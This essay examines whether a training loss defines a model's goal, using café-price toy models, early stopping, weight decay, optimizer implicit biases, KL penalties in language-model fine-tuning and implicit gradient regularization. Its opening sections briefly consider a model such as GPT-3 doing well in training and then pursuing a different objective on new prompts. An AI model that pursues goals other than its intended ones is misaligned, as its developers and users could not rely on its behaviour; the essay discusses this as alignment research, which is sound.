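Several people defended the older way of talking in replies to Turner. A commenter from the Alignment Research Center found it useful to ask whether bad behaviour would get a high loss, because training tends to correct such behaviour given enough time. The commenter added that if training selects for low loss across a wide range of situations, there is some reason to expect low loss in new ones. Another commenter argued that a reward function represents the designer's intention as well as it can if it rewards only the intended behaviour. Turner answered that it would be clearer to say which bad actions the function rewards, and in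 which situations.

Much of this can be settled by restating the questions. Whether bad behaviour would get a high loss depends on how a rule scores behaviour, and people can answer that without deciding whether the rule represents anything. The expectation of low loss in new situations is harder to restate because it assumes that a loss exists there.

### What was GPT-3's objective?

Users of the forum LessWrong had already argued about that assumption when they discussed what the base objective of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, was. "Base objective" is Hubinger and colleagues' term for the goal of the training process.

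The person who asked it was trying to imagine GPT-3 failing as the maze program might, by doing well in training and then pursuing something else. To say that GPT-3 does worse on a new prompt, one needs an objective that applies to new prompts. The objective might be to predict the next word of any text, of text assumed to be typical of the internet in 2019, or of text assumed to be a random sample from GPT-3's training data. The last is closest to what OpenAI did, but it does not define how well the model performs on a prompt that the data did not contain, so the failure would be impossible by definition.

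One participant accepted the third version and its consequence that there is no fact about what training signal GPT-3 received for text outside its training data. On this view, we can ask what signal it would have received if the text had been included, but that question is about a different training run.

Another participant thought the question was the wrong one to ask about language models. The idea of a base objective suits a designer who wants a model that optimises a specified objective, but many people who are hopeful about language models want a model that generalises in better ways than simply optimising predictive accuracy. This participant preferred to ask what sort of model the designers wanted and why they expected training to produce it, an approach Turner credits to Hubinger.

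The questioner tried to defend the term by allowing several reasonable versions of the objective. A model could conflict with all of them, and anyone who expects a model to pursue its training objective has to explain why it would pursue one version rather than another.

In the simpler café example, the loss is zero whether tea is £1, £3 or £5, as long as the cake price matches. If a customer then orders three teas, the predicted bill is £3, £9 or £15. The loss can't be used to choose between these predictions, because it depends only on the first bill. We can apply the general rule, half the squared error, to the new order only once someone supplies the right total.

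Cross-entropy works in the same way. The rule can score any prediction, given a correct answer. Training descends the loss this rule gives on particular examples, and that loss does not define a goal for anything else. A designer may intend the examples to represent a wider range of text, and if batches are sampled at random from that range, their average loss estimates the loss over all of it. But many different ranges could have produced the same batches, so the choice between them comes from the designer's intention, not from any number the program computed.

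The commenter from the Alignment Research Center suggested predicting GPT-3's response to a new prompt by asking what the best prediction would be if the prompt came from the training distribution, given what the model has learned and how well it can reason. In the commenter's experience, this generally works well. By Dennett's standard, that success is a reason to attribute an objective that extends beyond the batches. But the method requires an estimate of what the model has learned, which the loss does not provide. The three sets of café prices all have a loss of zero, so predicting the bill for three teas requires knowing which set training reached.

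## A preference for small weights, written into the loss or left to the procedure

The café program that starts from zero reaches small prices without any instruction to do so. Engineers often want small weights because they help keep a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. They can add a penalty to the loss, have the update rule shrink the weights, stop training early, or choose a starting point and an optimizer that lead to small weights.

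Only the penalty appears in the loss. If the loss is the goal of training, small weights should be part of the goal when an engineer uses a penalty and a side effect when the engineer uses another method. This distinction is hard to maintain because the methods can produce the same weights, in one case at every step of the run.

### Penalties and early stopping

In a simple example, a model has one weight, w, and a loss of ½s(w − w*)², where w* is the weight that fits the data best and s measures how sharply the loss rises on either side of it.

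A ridge penalty of strength λ adds ½λw² to the loss. At the new lowest point the two slopes cancel, so s(w − w*) + λw = 0, which gives

w = w* × s/(s + λ)

Now remove the penalty, start at zero and follow the slope in very small steps. The weight approaches w* quickly at first and then more slowly. If t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, then

w = w* × (1 − e^(−st))

Stopping at time t therefore also leaves the weight at some fraction of its best-fitting value. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, compared the two methods by setting λ to 1/t. For t = 1 the fractions are:

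| s | Penalty of strength 1 | Stopping at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Both methods keep a weight near zero if the data barely constrain it, and have little effect on it if the data constrain it tightly. No formula for λ in terms of t makes the fractions agree for every s, so the methods are not identical.

Ali and colleagues proved that, with λ = 1/t, the error from early stopping is at most 1.69 times the error from the penalty. Their result covers linear models with any number of weights and noisy data, and it measures error as the expected squared distance between the fitted weights and the true ones. The bound holds because the early-stopping fraction is at most about 1.30 times the penalty fraction. Early stopping therefore lets through at most 1.30², or 1.69, times as much noise, and it never falls further short of the true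 weights than the penalty does. When both methods are tuned as well as possible, the average error from early stopping is between 1 and 1.22 times the error from the penalty. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 weights, the ratio was 1.0036 at the best settings and never rose above 1.22.

Ali and colleagues also found a penalty that matches early stopping exactly. For one weight, its strength is s/(e^(st) − 1), which at t = 1 is 0.95 when s is 0.1 and 0.58 when s is 1. So an engineer who stops early gets the weights that minimise a penalised loss, but could not have written that loss before seeing the data, because s depends on the data.

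In the café, with no penalty and a learning rate of 1/6, the first step from zero lands on £0.83 and £1.67, the same prices that the ridge penalty gives. Someone who saw only these prices couldn't tell whether an engineer had written a penalty or stopped after one step. They could find out by resetting the prices in both programs to £4 and £0. The program with the penalty would return to £0.83 and £1.67, while the other would take its single step and stop at £4.17 and £0.33.

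### Weight decay

Another way to keep weights small is to multiply them by slightly less than one at every step:

θ_new = (1 − λ) θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Weight decay shrinks the weights in the update rule and adds no penalty to the loss L. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) proves the well-known result that, under plain gradient descent, weight decay produces the same steps as a ridge penalty of strength λ/η. The penalty adds (λ/η)θ to the gradient, and the update rule multiplies this by η, giving λθ, the amount that decay removes.

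Suppose the café program's prices are £1 and £2, and λ and η are both 0.1. These prices give the correct bill, so the slope of the loss is zero, and decay alone reduces them to £0.90 and £1.80. A penalty of strength 1 added to the loss would reduce them by the same amount.

An engineer can therefore move the preference for small weights out of the loss and into the update rule without changing any weight at any step. If only the loss counts as a goal, then small weights were a goal of training before this edit but not after it, even though training behaves the same way and recovers identically from any disturbance to the weights. This position is consistent, but it makes the goal depend on how someone arranged the code.

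The programs give different results if somebody changes the learning rate. Halving η while leaving the decay at 0.1 doubles the strength of the matching penalty, and the café prices settle at £0.71 and £1.43. With the penalty written into the loss, they would still settle at £0.83 and £1.67.

With Adam, the two methods differ even at a fixed learning rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the two updates side by side. If m is Adam's running average of recent slopes and v is that of their squares, and we leave out a small constant, they are:

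- penalty in the loss: θ_new = θ_old − η (m + λθ_old)/√v
- decay in the update rule: θ_new = θ_old − η m/√v − ηλθ_old

When the penalty is written into the loss, Adam divides its pull on each weight by the usual size of that weight's recent slopes. Suppose that two weights both equal 1, that the penalty strength λ is 0.01, and that recent slopes have been about 10 for one weight and 0.1 for the other. With learning rate η, the penalty pulls the first weight towards zero by 0.001η and the second by 0.1η, a hundred times as much. Weight decay, which is applied outside the loss, pulls both weights towards zero by 0.01η.

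Loshchilov and Hutter proved that no single penalty strength can make up for this. If the scaling never changed, a penalty with a separate strength for each weight would work. But Adam changes its scaling at every step, so the matching penalty would have to change too. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) adds that the equivalence fails even for gradient descent with momentum, a simpler rule that carries over part of each step into the next.

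Software libraries had commonly implemented only the penalty for Adam, often under the name "weight decay", so engineers who asked for weight decay were getting the penalty instead. Loshchilov and Hutter called their corrected version AdamW, and it reduced errors on new images by about 15% relative to Adam with the penalty. A typical decay setting for training language models is now 0.1, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*.

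AdamW's preference for small weights is written into its code. It acts at every step, and an engineer chooses its strength. It still counts as an implicit bias under the usual definition because it isn't a term in the loss. Whether a preference is in the loss is therefore a different question from whether someone introduced it on purpose.

### Choosing between perfect fits

A penalty, weight decay and early stopping all leave the café bill short of £5. The starting point and the optimizer can lead training to small prices without reducing accuracy, because they determine which of the perfect fits it reaches.

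Gradient descent from zero ends at £1 and £2. Sign descent ignores the size of each slope and moves every weight by the same amount in whichever direction lowers the loss. Adam without its running averages is sign descent, because it divides each slope by its own size, which gives 1 or −1. From zero, both prices rise together until three times their shared value equals £5. The steps have to shrink near the end, or the program will overshoot. Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the steepest slope, which here is always the cake price.

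| Update rule | Tea | Cake | What it makes as small as possible | Three teas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | £1.00 | £2.00 | sum of squared prices | £3.00 |
| Sign descent | £1.67 | £1.67 | largest price | £5.00 |
| Coordinate descent | £0.00 | £2.50 | sum of prices | £0.00 |

All three programs have the same loss function and reduce it to zero. Each finds prices that are small by a different measure, and the three programs give different answers for what three teas cost.

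The starting point matters just as much. For a squared-error loss like this one, gradient descent ends at the perfect fit nearest to where it started, so it finds small weights only if it starts at zero.

### Classification without a lowest point

Classifiers are more complicated because their weights may never stop growing. Suppose a classifier has one training example, with inputs (1, 2) and the correct answer yes, and it outputs yes when w₁ + 2w₂ is positive. Its cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−(w₁ + 2w₂))). With weights of 1 and 2, w₁ + 2w₂ is 5 and the loss is 0.0067. Doubling the weights reduces the loss to 0.000045, and doubling them again reduces it further. No finite weights minimise this loss, so there are no perfect fits to choose between.

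Doubling all the weights of a linear classifier never changes an answer from yes to no, so only the direction of the weights affects the answers. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied linear classifiers whose training examples a straight boundary can separate. They proved that gradient descent turns the weights towards the direction with the largest margin, which is the distance between the boundary and the nearest example. The loss has no term for the margin or the size of the weights.

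The result follows from how the gradient sums the examples' contributions. As the weights grow, each contribution shrinks exponentially with the example's distance from the boundary, so the nearest examples soon supply almost all of the gradient. The weights then become almost entirely a weighted sum of those examples, which is a defining property of the boundary with the largest margin.

With the single example, the best direction is (1, 2). If the classifier starts at (3, 0), gradient descent keeps adding multiples of (1, 2) until the starting weights hardly matter. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) points out that the starting point affects the final result for losses such as squared error, but not for separable classification. So this implicit bias passes the return test, because training would turn the weights back towards the same direction wherever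 someone moved them.

The weights would take a very long time to settle into their final direction, in which the second weight is twice the first. When the example classifier has gone from (3, 0) to (6, 6), the two weights are only equal, and the loss is already about 0.000000015. By the time the second weight is 1.9 times the first, at (60, 114), the loss is about 10^(−125). Soudry and colleagues showed that in general, after t training steps, the loss falls in proportion to 1/t, while the error in the direction typically shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t.

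They suggest this explains why it can help to keep training a classifier that already gets every training example right. The margin may still be improving even if the loss on test examples has started to rise. *Position* (2026) mentions experiments in which Lyu and Li found the same steady growth of the margin in small image-recognition networks. An engineer who trains longer for this reason is using the loss as a means of increasing the margin.

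Changing the optimizer changes which margin training maximizes. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam moves toward the largest margin when the size of the weights is measured by the largest weight, which is also what sign descent keeps small in the café. For the single example, this direction is (1, 1). The proof covers training that uses all the data at each step. According to *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025), Adam with one example per step can instead maximize the same margin as gradient descent, depending on the data, whereas the margin maximized by Signum, a form of sign descent, does not depend on batch size. An engineer who changes Adam's batch size only to fit the computer's memory might therefore get a different classifier.

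Soudry and colleagues cite an earlier result by Rosset and others, who added a penalty to the same kind of loss and let its strength shrink towards zero. The weights again approached the direction with the largest margin. In the café, a ridge penalty of strength λ gives prices of 5/(5 + λ) times £1 and £2, which approach the full prices as λ shrinks. Zhao treats the classification and regression results as counterparts, with the maximum margin in one corresponding to the smallest sum of squares in the other. In both, gradient descent with no penalty gives the same result as an infinitely weak penalty.

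### Staying close to a language model's starting point

Developers first train a large language model on a huge amount of text and then fine-tune it on narrower tasks. Zero is no longer the natural starting point for fine-tuning, because the model's weights already hold everything it has learned so far. Fine-tuning can damage older skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a fixed set of answers. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the current version of the model writes answers, a program scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

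Like a preference for small weights, a preference for staying close to the starting model can be written into the objective or left to the procedure. In reinforcement learning, designers often write it in by subtracting β times the KL divergence from the starting model, which is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) describes the purpose as stopping the model from drifting too far and perhaps forgetting how to model language. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) points out that supervised fine-tuning usually controls drift implicitly, through small learning rates and early stopping.

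Suppose a model answers A with probability 0.3, B with probability 0.1 and C with probability 0.6, and both A and B are correct. Any split between A and B earns the full reward. The split closest to the starting model keeps the original ratio, with A at 0.75 and B at 0.25, and has a KL divergence of 0.92 from that model. Always answering A has a divergence of 1.20, and always answering B has one of 2.30. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that all happen to use B would lead the model to always answer B.

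A written penalty affects how often the model is correct, as well as how it splits its correct answers between A and B. With β = 1 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the best compromise gives A a probability of 0.48, B 0.16 and C 0.36, so the model is still wrong more than a third of the time. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) stresses that changing the strength of the penalty changes the learning objective. With β = 0.05, C's probability falls almost to zero, and A and B keep their ratio of three to one.

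Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested whether reinforcement learning stays close to the starting model without any such penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They set the KL penalty and weight decay to zero and rewarded only success. They then compared dozens of runs each of reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning at similar levels of skill on the new task. Reinforcement learning left performance on older tasks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it substantially, most of all after training on mathematics.

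To find out why, they built a small experiment that they could run hundreds of times. They took a network that had already learned to classify pictures of clothing and trained it to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. The network could answer by naming any digit of the right kind, so it had many equally good ways to answer. They then measured how much it had forgotten about the clothing. The KL divergence from the starting network, measured only on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for between 34% and 58%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%. Staying close to the starting network in behaviour therefore seems to preserve old skills more than staying close in weights.

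Shenfeld and colleagues also separated two features of reinforcement learning, that the model trains on its own answers and that it learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. On the science questions, training on the model's current answers kept it close to the starting model, whether or not the method also used wrong answers. Training on a fixed set of answers did not. In the digit experiment, the network forgot even less after supervised fine-tuning on answers chosen to be as close as possible to the starting network than after reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning is not the only way to stay close, or the best.

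Shenfeld and colleagues support this with a proof that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the model with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model among those that earn full reward. The conditions include nearly exact updates and a family of models with a convenient geometry. They acknowledge that neural networks generally lack this geometry. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different conclusion in another simplified model. Without a penalty, training ends up using only the correct strategies that were most likely at the start. With a penalty whose strength shrinks towards zero, it keeps the surviving strategies in their original proportions.

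In the three-answer example, A is three times as likely as B at the start, so the model tries it three times as often and strengthens it more. By Cheng and colleagues' account, the model would eventually always answer A. Its divergence from the starting model would then be 1.20, which is much lower than if it always answered B but higher than the minimum of 0.92. Their experiments also show some narrowing. On 240 questions, the average number of distinct approaches a model used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after reinforcement learning. I therefore trust the broad claim that on-policy training tends to stay near the starting model more than the exact claim that it finds the nearest solution.

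Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, tested the broad claim on two families of language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on following instructions, general knowledge or an arithmetic game, and measured its accuracy on the other tasks. Supervised fine-tuning on the arithmetic game raised the largest model's accuracy at the game by 25.5 percentage points but lowered its accuracy on other tasks by 36.4 points. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy at the game by 60.4 points and on other tasks by half a point. When the same model was trained to follow instructions, supervised fine-tuning raised its accuracy more than reinforcement learning did (25.2 points against 18.4), but also lowered its accuracy on other tasks more (27.8 points against 3.4).

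The loss in these reinforcement learning runs included a KL penalty of strength 0.05, so Chen and colleagues repeated the runs with the penalty set to zero. The balance between learning and forgetting stayed about the same, except when they trained the Llama models to follow instructions. So in most cases, the penalty added little to what the training procedure already did.

Another of their results is hard to explain with a simple theory of closeness. They tried supervised fine-tuning on correct answers that the starting model had written itself. By Shenfeld and colleagues' reasoning, these answers are samples from the closest fully correct model, yet training on them caused severe forgetting. Repeated training on a small, fixed sample probably moved the model away from the distribution the sample came from. Collecting new answers at the start of each pass through the data prevented most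 of the forgetting. Chen and colleagues also found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), a small study that used another measure of distance, reports two models that drifted equally far but retained 83% and 95% of their earlier performance.

Keeping a model close to its earlier behaviour on one task may not prevent forgetting when the tasks keep changing. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on five visual reasoning tasks in turn. With reinforcement learning and no KL penalty, the model's accuracy averaged 59.3% when tested on each task immediately after training on it, and 48.5% when tested on all five at the end. With the penalty, the figures were 58.7% and 52.2%. Supervised fine-tuning forgot more, falling from 62.8% to 40.3%. Across three model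 sizes, the penalty consistently reduced learning but did not reliably improve retention. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the penalty limiting changes in behaviour on the current task, while forgetting consists of changes on earlier ones.

### Does a preference have to be in the loss to be a goal?

Weight decay under plain gradient descent is the clearest problem for the view that only preferences in the loss are goals. A defender could instead count as a goal any preference that training restores after a disturbance. This test would include the ridge penalty and weight decay, but also the maximum margin, which nobody wrote down. It would exclude the smallest café prices, because gradient descent never returns to them from another perfect fit.

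It would also separate the two ways of staying close to a language model's starting point. A program with a KL penalty keeps a frozen copy of the starting model and compares the new model with it throughout training. If someone pushed the model in the three-answer example towards B, the penalty would pull it back to the original ratio. A program without the penalty has no record of the starting model. Once every answer earned the full reward, there would be nothing left to correct, and the model would stay near where the push left it. By this standard, closeness is a goal of the first program only, even if both produce the same model when nobody pushes it.

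A preference that only breaks ties can still be a goal. A traveller who takes the cheapest of the trains that arrive on time cares about the price, even though punctuality comes first. This is a problem for another defence, on which an implicit bias is too minor to be a goal because the loss comes first and the bias only breaks ties. That ranking fits the café and the comparison with an infinitely weak penalty well. When the loss leaves as much open as the café bill does, though, the tie-breaker also determines most of what anyone would want to know about the result.

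The ranking fails altogether when the procedure affects how well the model fits its data. The clothing network's loss was still well above zero after ten passes, so its training had not reached a set of equally good solutions. Suppose a model has two weights that should both be 1, with s equal to 10 for the first and 0.1 for the second. By t = 1, gradient descent has brought the first weight to 1.00 and the second to only 0.095. Sign descent moves both at the same rate, so when one is at 0.5 the other is too. If training stops at either point, the optimizer has determined how well the model fits each part of the data.

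Early stopping can reasonably be seen as interrupting a process on its way to the lowest loss, but weight decay changes where the process ends up. The café program with decay settles at £0.83 and £1.67, and however long it runs, it never reaches prices that balance the bill. If it is minimising anything, it is the loss plus a penalty that nobody coded. With AdamW, even that penalty would have to change from step to step. Finite steps can have a similar effect without any decay, so the function that best describes where training is heading may not be the one in the code.

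## The penalty that finite steps add to gradient descent

Gradient descent calculates the slope at the start of each step, then moves the parameters the whole distance as if the slope stayed the same. On the side of a valley the slope flattens towards the bottom, so a program that kept recalculating it would not move as far. Barrett and Dherin (2020) showed in *Implicit Gradient Regularization* that, because of these out-of-date slopes, gradient descent behaves roughly like a program that recalculates the slope continuously but whose loss includes an added penalty on steep slopes.

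### Deriving the penalty

The derivation uses backward error analysis, a method from the study of numerical computation. It looks for a slightly different problem that an approximate calculation solves almost exactly, whereas the usual check measures how far the calculation's answer is from the right one. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) describes it as a tool for understanding "what a numerical algorithm actually solves".

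The original problem here is smooth descent, in which the parameters move downhill continuously, always following the current slope. For one parameter θ, the equation is dθ/dt = −L′, where L′ is the slope of the loss and t is time. One step of gradient descent with learning rate h (the η of earlier formulas) corresponds to smooth descent for a time h.

1. Gradient descent moves the parameter from θ to θ − hL′.
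2. Smooth descent starts at the same speed, −L′, but its speed changes as the slope does. By the chain rule, its acceleration is L′L″, where L″ is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. An acceleration adds half its size times the time squared, so smooth descent arrives at θ − hL′ + ½h²L′L″, ignoring terms in h³ and beyond.
3. To make smooth descent land where gradient descent does, we add a correction hf to its speed. Over a time h this moves the parameter by h²f, which cancels the discrepancy if f = −½L′L″.
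4. The derivative of (L′)² is 2L′L″, so the correction hf is minus the derivative of (h/4)(L′)². The corrected path is therefore smooth descent on L + (h/4)(L′)².

With many parameters, the squared slope becomes the sum of all the squared slopes, ‖∇L‖². The result is the modified loss:

L + (h/4)‖∇L‖²

Suppose L = θ²/2, with a starting point of θ = 1 and a step size of h = 0.1. The slope equals θ, so one gradient descent step goes to 0.9000. Smooth descent on L goes to e^(−0.1), or 0.9048. The modified loss is θ²/2 + 0.025θ², which has a slope of 1.05θ, so smooth descent on it goes to e^(−0.105), or 0.9003. Halving h reduces the gap between smooth descent and the actual step to about a quarter for the original loss and about an eighth for the modified loss.

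### A different path to the same minima

The slope of the modified loss is L′(1 + ½hL″), which is zero wherever L′ is zero. The modified loss therefore keeps every stationary point of the original, where smooth descent would stop. A new one could appear only where the curvature L″ is exactly −2/h, and the approximation is unreliable for curvature that strong. A ridge penalty, in contrast, moves the minimum, which is why it left the café bill at £4.17.

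In the café example, the sum of the squared slopes is always ten times the loss, so adding the hidden penalty multiplies the loss by (1 + 2.5h). The program follows the same straight line to £1 and £2, but moves a little faster.

Barrett and Dherin used a model in which the path does change. It multiplies two numbers, a and b, and tries to get 0.6. Any pair with the right product has zero loss, so the solutions form a curve. The sum of the squared slopes is now 2(a² + b²) times the loss, so at any given loss the penalty is smaller for smaller numbers. Starting from a = 2.8 and b = 3.5, the end points are roughly:

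| Process | a | b | a² + b² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth descent on the loss | 0.28 | 2.12 | 4.57 |
| Smooth descent on the modified loss | 0.29 | 2.05 | 4.29 |
| Gradient descent, h = 0.025 | 0.30 | 2.02 | 4.18 |

The penalty accounts for most of the difference between gradient descent and smooth descent, even though it is zero at all three end points. It affects the path earlier in the descent, while the slopes are still steep.

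Barrett and Dherin expected the same effect to lead large networks to flatter regions, where small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss and models often do better on new data. They trained networks to classify handwritten digits and found that those trained with higher learning rates had gentler slopes and classified new digits more accurately. But a higher learning rate can affect training in other ways, so we can't conclude from this correlation that the hidden penalty was responsible.

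### Small batches

The derivation assumes that every step uses all the data. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended it to training in small batches. If L_k is the loss on batch k, the modified loss becomes

L + (h/4) × the average of ‖∇L_k‖² over the batches

This penalty can move the minimum because the slopes of different batches can cancel in the full loss without each being zero. Suppose a program is learning the price of a tea from two receipts, one showing £2 for one tea and the other £2 for two. The average squared error is lowest at £1.20. At that price the receipts contribute slopes of −0.8 and 0.8, which cancel, so full-batch gradient descent stops there.

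Suppose the program now uses one receipt at a time, with a learning rate of 0.1. If it always uses the receipt for a single tea first, its estimate of the price at the end of each pass settles at £1.13. In the opposite order, it settles at £1.22. If the program shuffles the receipts before each pass, the estimate averages £1.17. The modified loss has its minimum at £1.18, which is closer to this average than £1.20, the minimum of the loss in the code.

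When a model can fit every example perfectly, the gradients of all batches reach zero at the same parameters, so the penalty doesn't move the minima. Otherwise, the penalty also discourages parameters where the batch gradients differ. This part of the penalty grows with the learning rate divided by the batch size, so smaller batches strengthen it.

Smith and colleagues' result describes the average over all orders of the batches, not any single run. It also assumes that each pass uses every example exactly once, which Beneventano (2024) says is the default in PyTorch, in *Towards Understanding the Implicit Regularization Effect of SGD*. A more serious limitation is that the result requires the learning rate times the number of batches per pass to be small. Smith and colleagues call this an extreme approximation, since a pass usually contains many batches.

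### Adam can have the opposite preference

Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2024), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, carried out the same analysis for Adam. Let β be the fraction of its running average of slopes that Adam keeps at each step, and ρ the fraction of its running average of squared slopes. For full-batch training, with slopes that are not too small, the modified loss is approximately

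L + (h/2) × [(1 + β)/(1 − β) − (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)] × ‖∇L‖₁

where ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the slopes' sizes, ignoring their signs. The smooth path still divides each slope of this function by the size of the corresponding slope of L, as Adam does.

With the common settings β = 0.9 and ρ = 0.999, the bracket is 19 − 1,999, or −1,980, so the term rewards steep slopes instead of penalizing them. The sign is negative because, when slopes are shrinking, the average of squared slopes still contains older, larger values. Adam therefore divides by too much and moves less far in the directions that would flatten the slopes further. The average of the slopes themselves has the opposite effect, but with these settings older values fade from it much faster.

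Late in training, the slopes may become small compared with the constant Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero. The hidden term then becomes a penalty on squared slopes, as in gradient descent.

Cattaneo and colleagues trained an image classifier with full-batch Adam at various settings. Raising ρ tended to increase the sum of the slopes and reduce accuracy on new pictures, and raising β tended to do the reverse, as the formula predicts. They suggest this may help explain reports that Adam generalises worse than gradient descent. They also note that Adam often does better for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, so the explanation is incomplete. Later work includes *How Memory in Optimization Algorithms Implicitly Modifies the Loss* (2025), on other update rules with memory, and *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2026).

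An engineer who replaces gradient descent with Adam may therefore reverse a preference that the loss function never mentioned.

### Writing the penalty into the code

If the hidden penalty explains why larger steps help, adding it to the loss should bring the same benefit with small steps. Barrett and Dherin first tested this on their two-number model, using a tiny learning rate and an added penalty as strong as the one hidden in steps of size 1. Gradient descent diverges with steps of that size, so training with the added penalty ended at smaller numbers than larger steps alone could reach. They then added a penalty to the loss of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy on new photographs rose by more than 12%.

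Smith and colleagues ran a closer comparison, also on CIFAR-10. They trained a small network for 6,400 passes in batches of 32. With the ordinary loss, accuracy on new photographs was highest at a learning rate of 1/64. They then fixed the learning rate at 1/512 and added the batch penalty, with a coefficient that took the place of h in the formula. The penalty clearly improved accuracy at this small learning rate, and the best coefficient was also 1/64. The match is good evidence for the theory, because nothing in the experiment forced the two values to be equal.

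Many researchers had thought that small batches help because they add randomness to each step. Smith and colleagues tested this by splitting each update into 16 smaller steps on the same batch. If the total movement per batch is unchanged, this keeps roughly the same randomness but makes the hidden penalty 16 times weaker. A larger network that reached 93.5% accuracy with ordinary training reached only 88.8% this way, even with the best learning rate for each method.

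Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, removed the random batches altogether. They trained ResNet-18 on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs at every step and tried to match the accuracy of ordinary training with batches of 128.

| Training method | Steps | Accuracy on new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
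| All data at once, otherwise similar settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training, new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with a limit on the gradient's size | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with the penalty and twice the learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| The same, with the penalty on blocks of 32 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Geiping and colleagues used the penalty that Smith and colleagues had derived, calculating it on fixed blocks of photographs. The blocks contained 128 photographs in every row but the last. Doubling the learning rate without the penalty slightly reduced accuracy, to 93.75%, so the penalty was necessary for the final improvement. But before they added it, longer training and the limit on the gradient's size, which keeps steps from becoming too long, had already closed about 18 percentage points of the original 20-point gap.

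These runs still used random crops and reflections of the photographs. To remove that randomness too, Geiping and colleagues trained on ten fixed copies of the data, altered in advance, and reached 95.11% accuracy. They also added the penalty to ordinary small-batch training, where it made little difference (95.81%). They take this as a sign that small batches already provide the penalty's benefit.

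None of these experiments shows that the two kinds of training produce the same network. Two networks can each classify 95.7% of photographs correctly and still misclassify different ones. The match is therefore looser than the one between weight decay and a ridge penalty, which can produce the same weights at every step.

### Does it matter where the term is written?

The example with L = θ²/2 gives a closer match. One program takes a single step of size 0.1 and reaches θ = 0.9000. A second program adds 0.025 times the squared slope to the loss, takes 100 steps of size 0.001, and reaches θ = 0.9003. If only terms written into the loss can be goals, gentle slopes are a goal of the second program but not the first, even though both reach almost the same parameter value.

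Someone could object that the goal of a process can't depend on where a programmer writes a term, so either both programs have gentle slopes as a goal or neither does. Weight decay raised the same problem, but there an engineer had at least written the shrinking of the weights into the update rule. No line of ordinary gradient descent computes a sum of squared slopes or is written to reduce one.

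This objection applies to more than step size. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate hidden penalties without deriving them. If training ends at weights where the loss still has a slope, the method estimates a penalty with an equal and opposite slope there. Researchers can then add that penalty to the loss, remove the feature of training that produced it implicitly, and retrain to see whether the weights come out the same. The paper recovers the preference for small weights that comes from early stopping, and also studies dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. If writing a penalty down makes it a goal, this method could turn many side effects of training into goals without changing the result much.

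Rudoler and colleagues caution that a match shows the two procedures are equivalent in function on the training data, but not that the original procedure used the penalty. A defender of the written loss can add that the two programs respond differently to changes, such as halving the step size. Over the same total time, two steps of 0.05 without the written penalty take the parameter to 0.9025, because the hidden penalty has halved. The program with the written penalty still goes to about 0.9003 when its steps are halved.

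Smith and colleagues saw a similar difference in real networks. With the ordinary loss, the learning rate that gave the best accuracy on new photographs was 16 times the one that gave the best accuracy on the training photographs. When the penalty was written into the code, the two rates were equal. Large steps no longer had a special benefit because the penalty no longer depended on them.

The programs can also respond differently to a new loss. If the target changes from 0 to 3, so that L = (θ − 3)²/2, ordinary gradient descent goes to 3, and its hidden penalty changes to match. The other program would settle at about 2.86 if the programmer had written the penalty as 0.025θ², which was correct for the old loss.

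This reply works against these programs, but a programmer can remove the differences. If the code calculates the penalty from the slope of whatever loss it is given, the program also goes to 3. The coefficient can also depend on the learning rate, as it did in the full-batch runs of Geiping and colleagues. A program that divides each step of size h into 100 parts and sets the penalty's coefficient to h/4 would closely imitate ordinary gradient descent when either the loss or h changes. So the reply can't show that writing a term down always changes how training responds.

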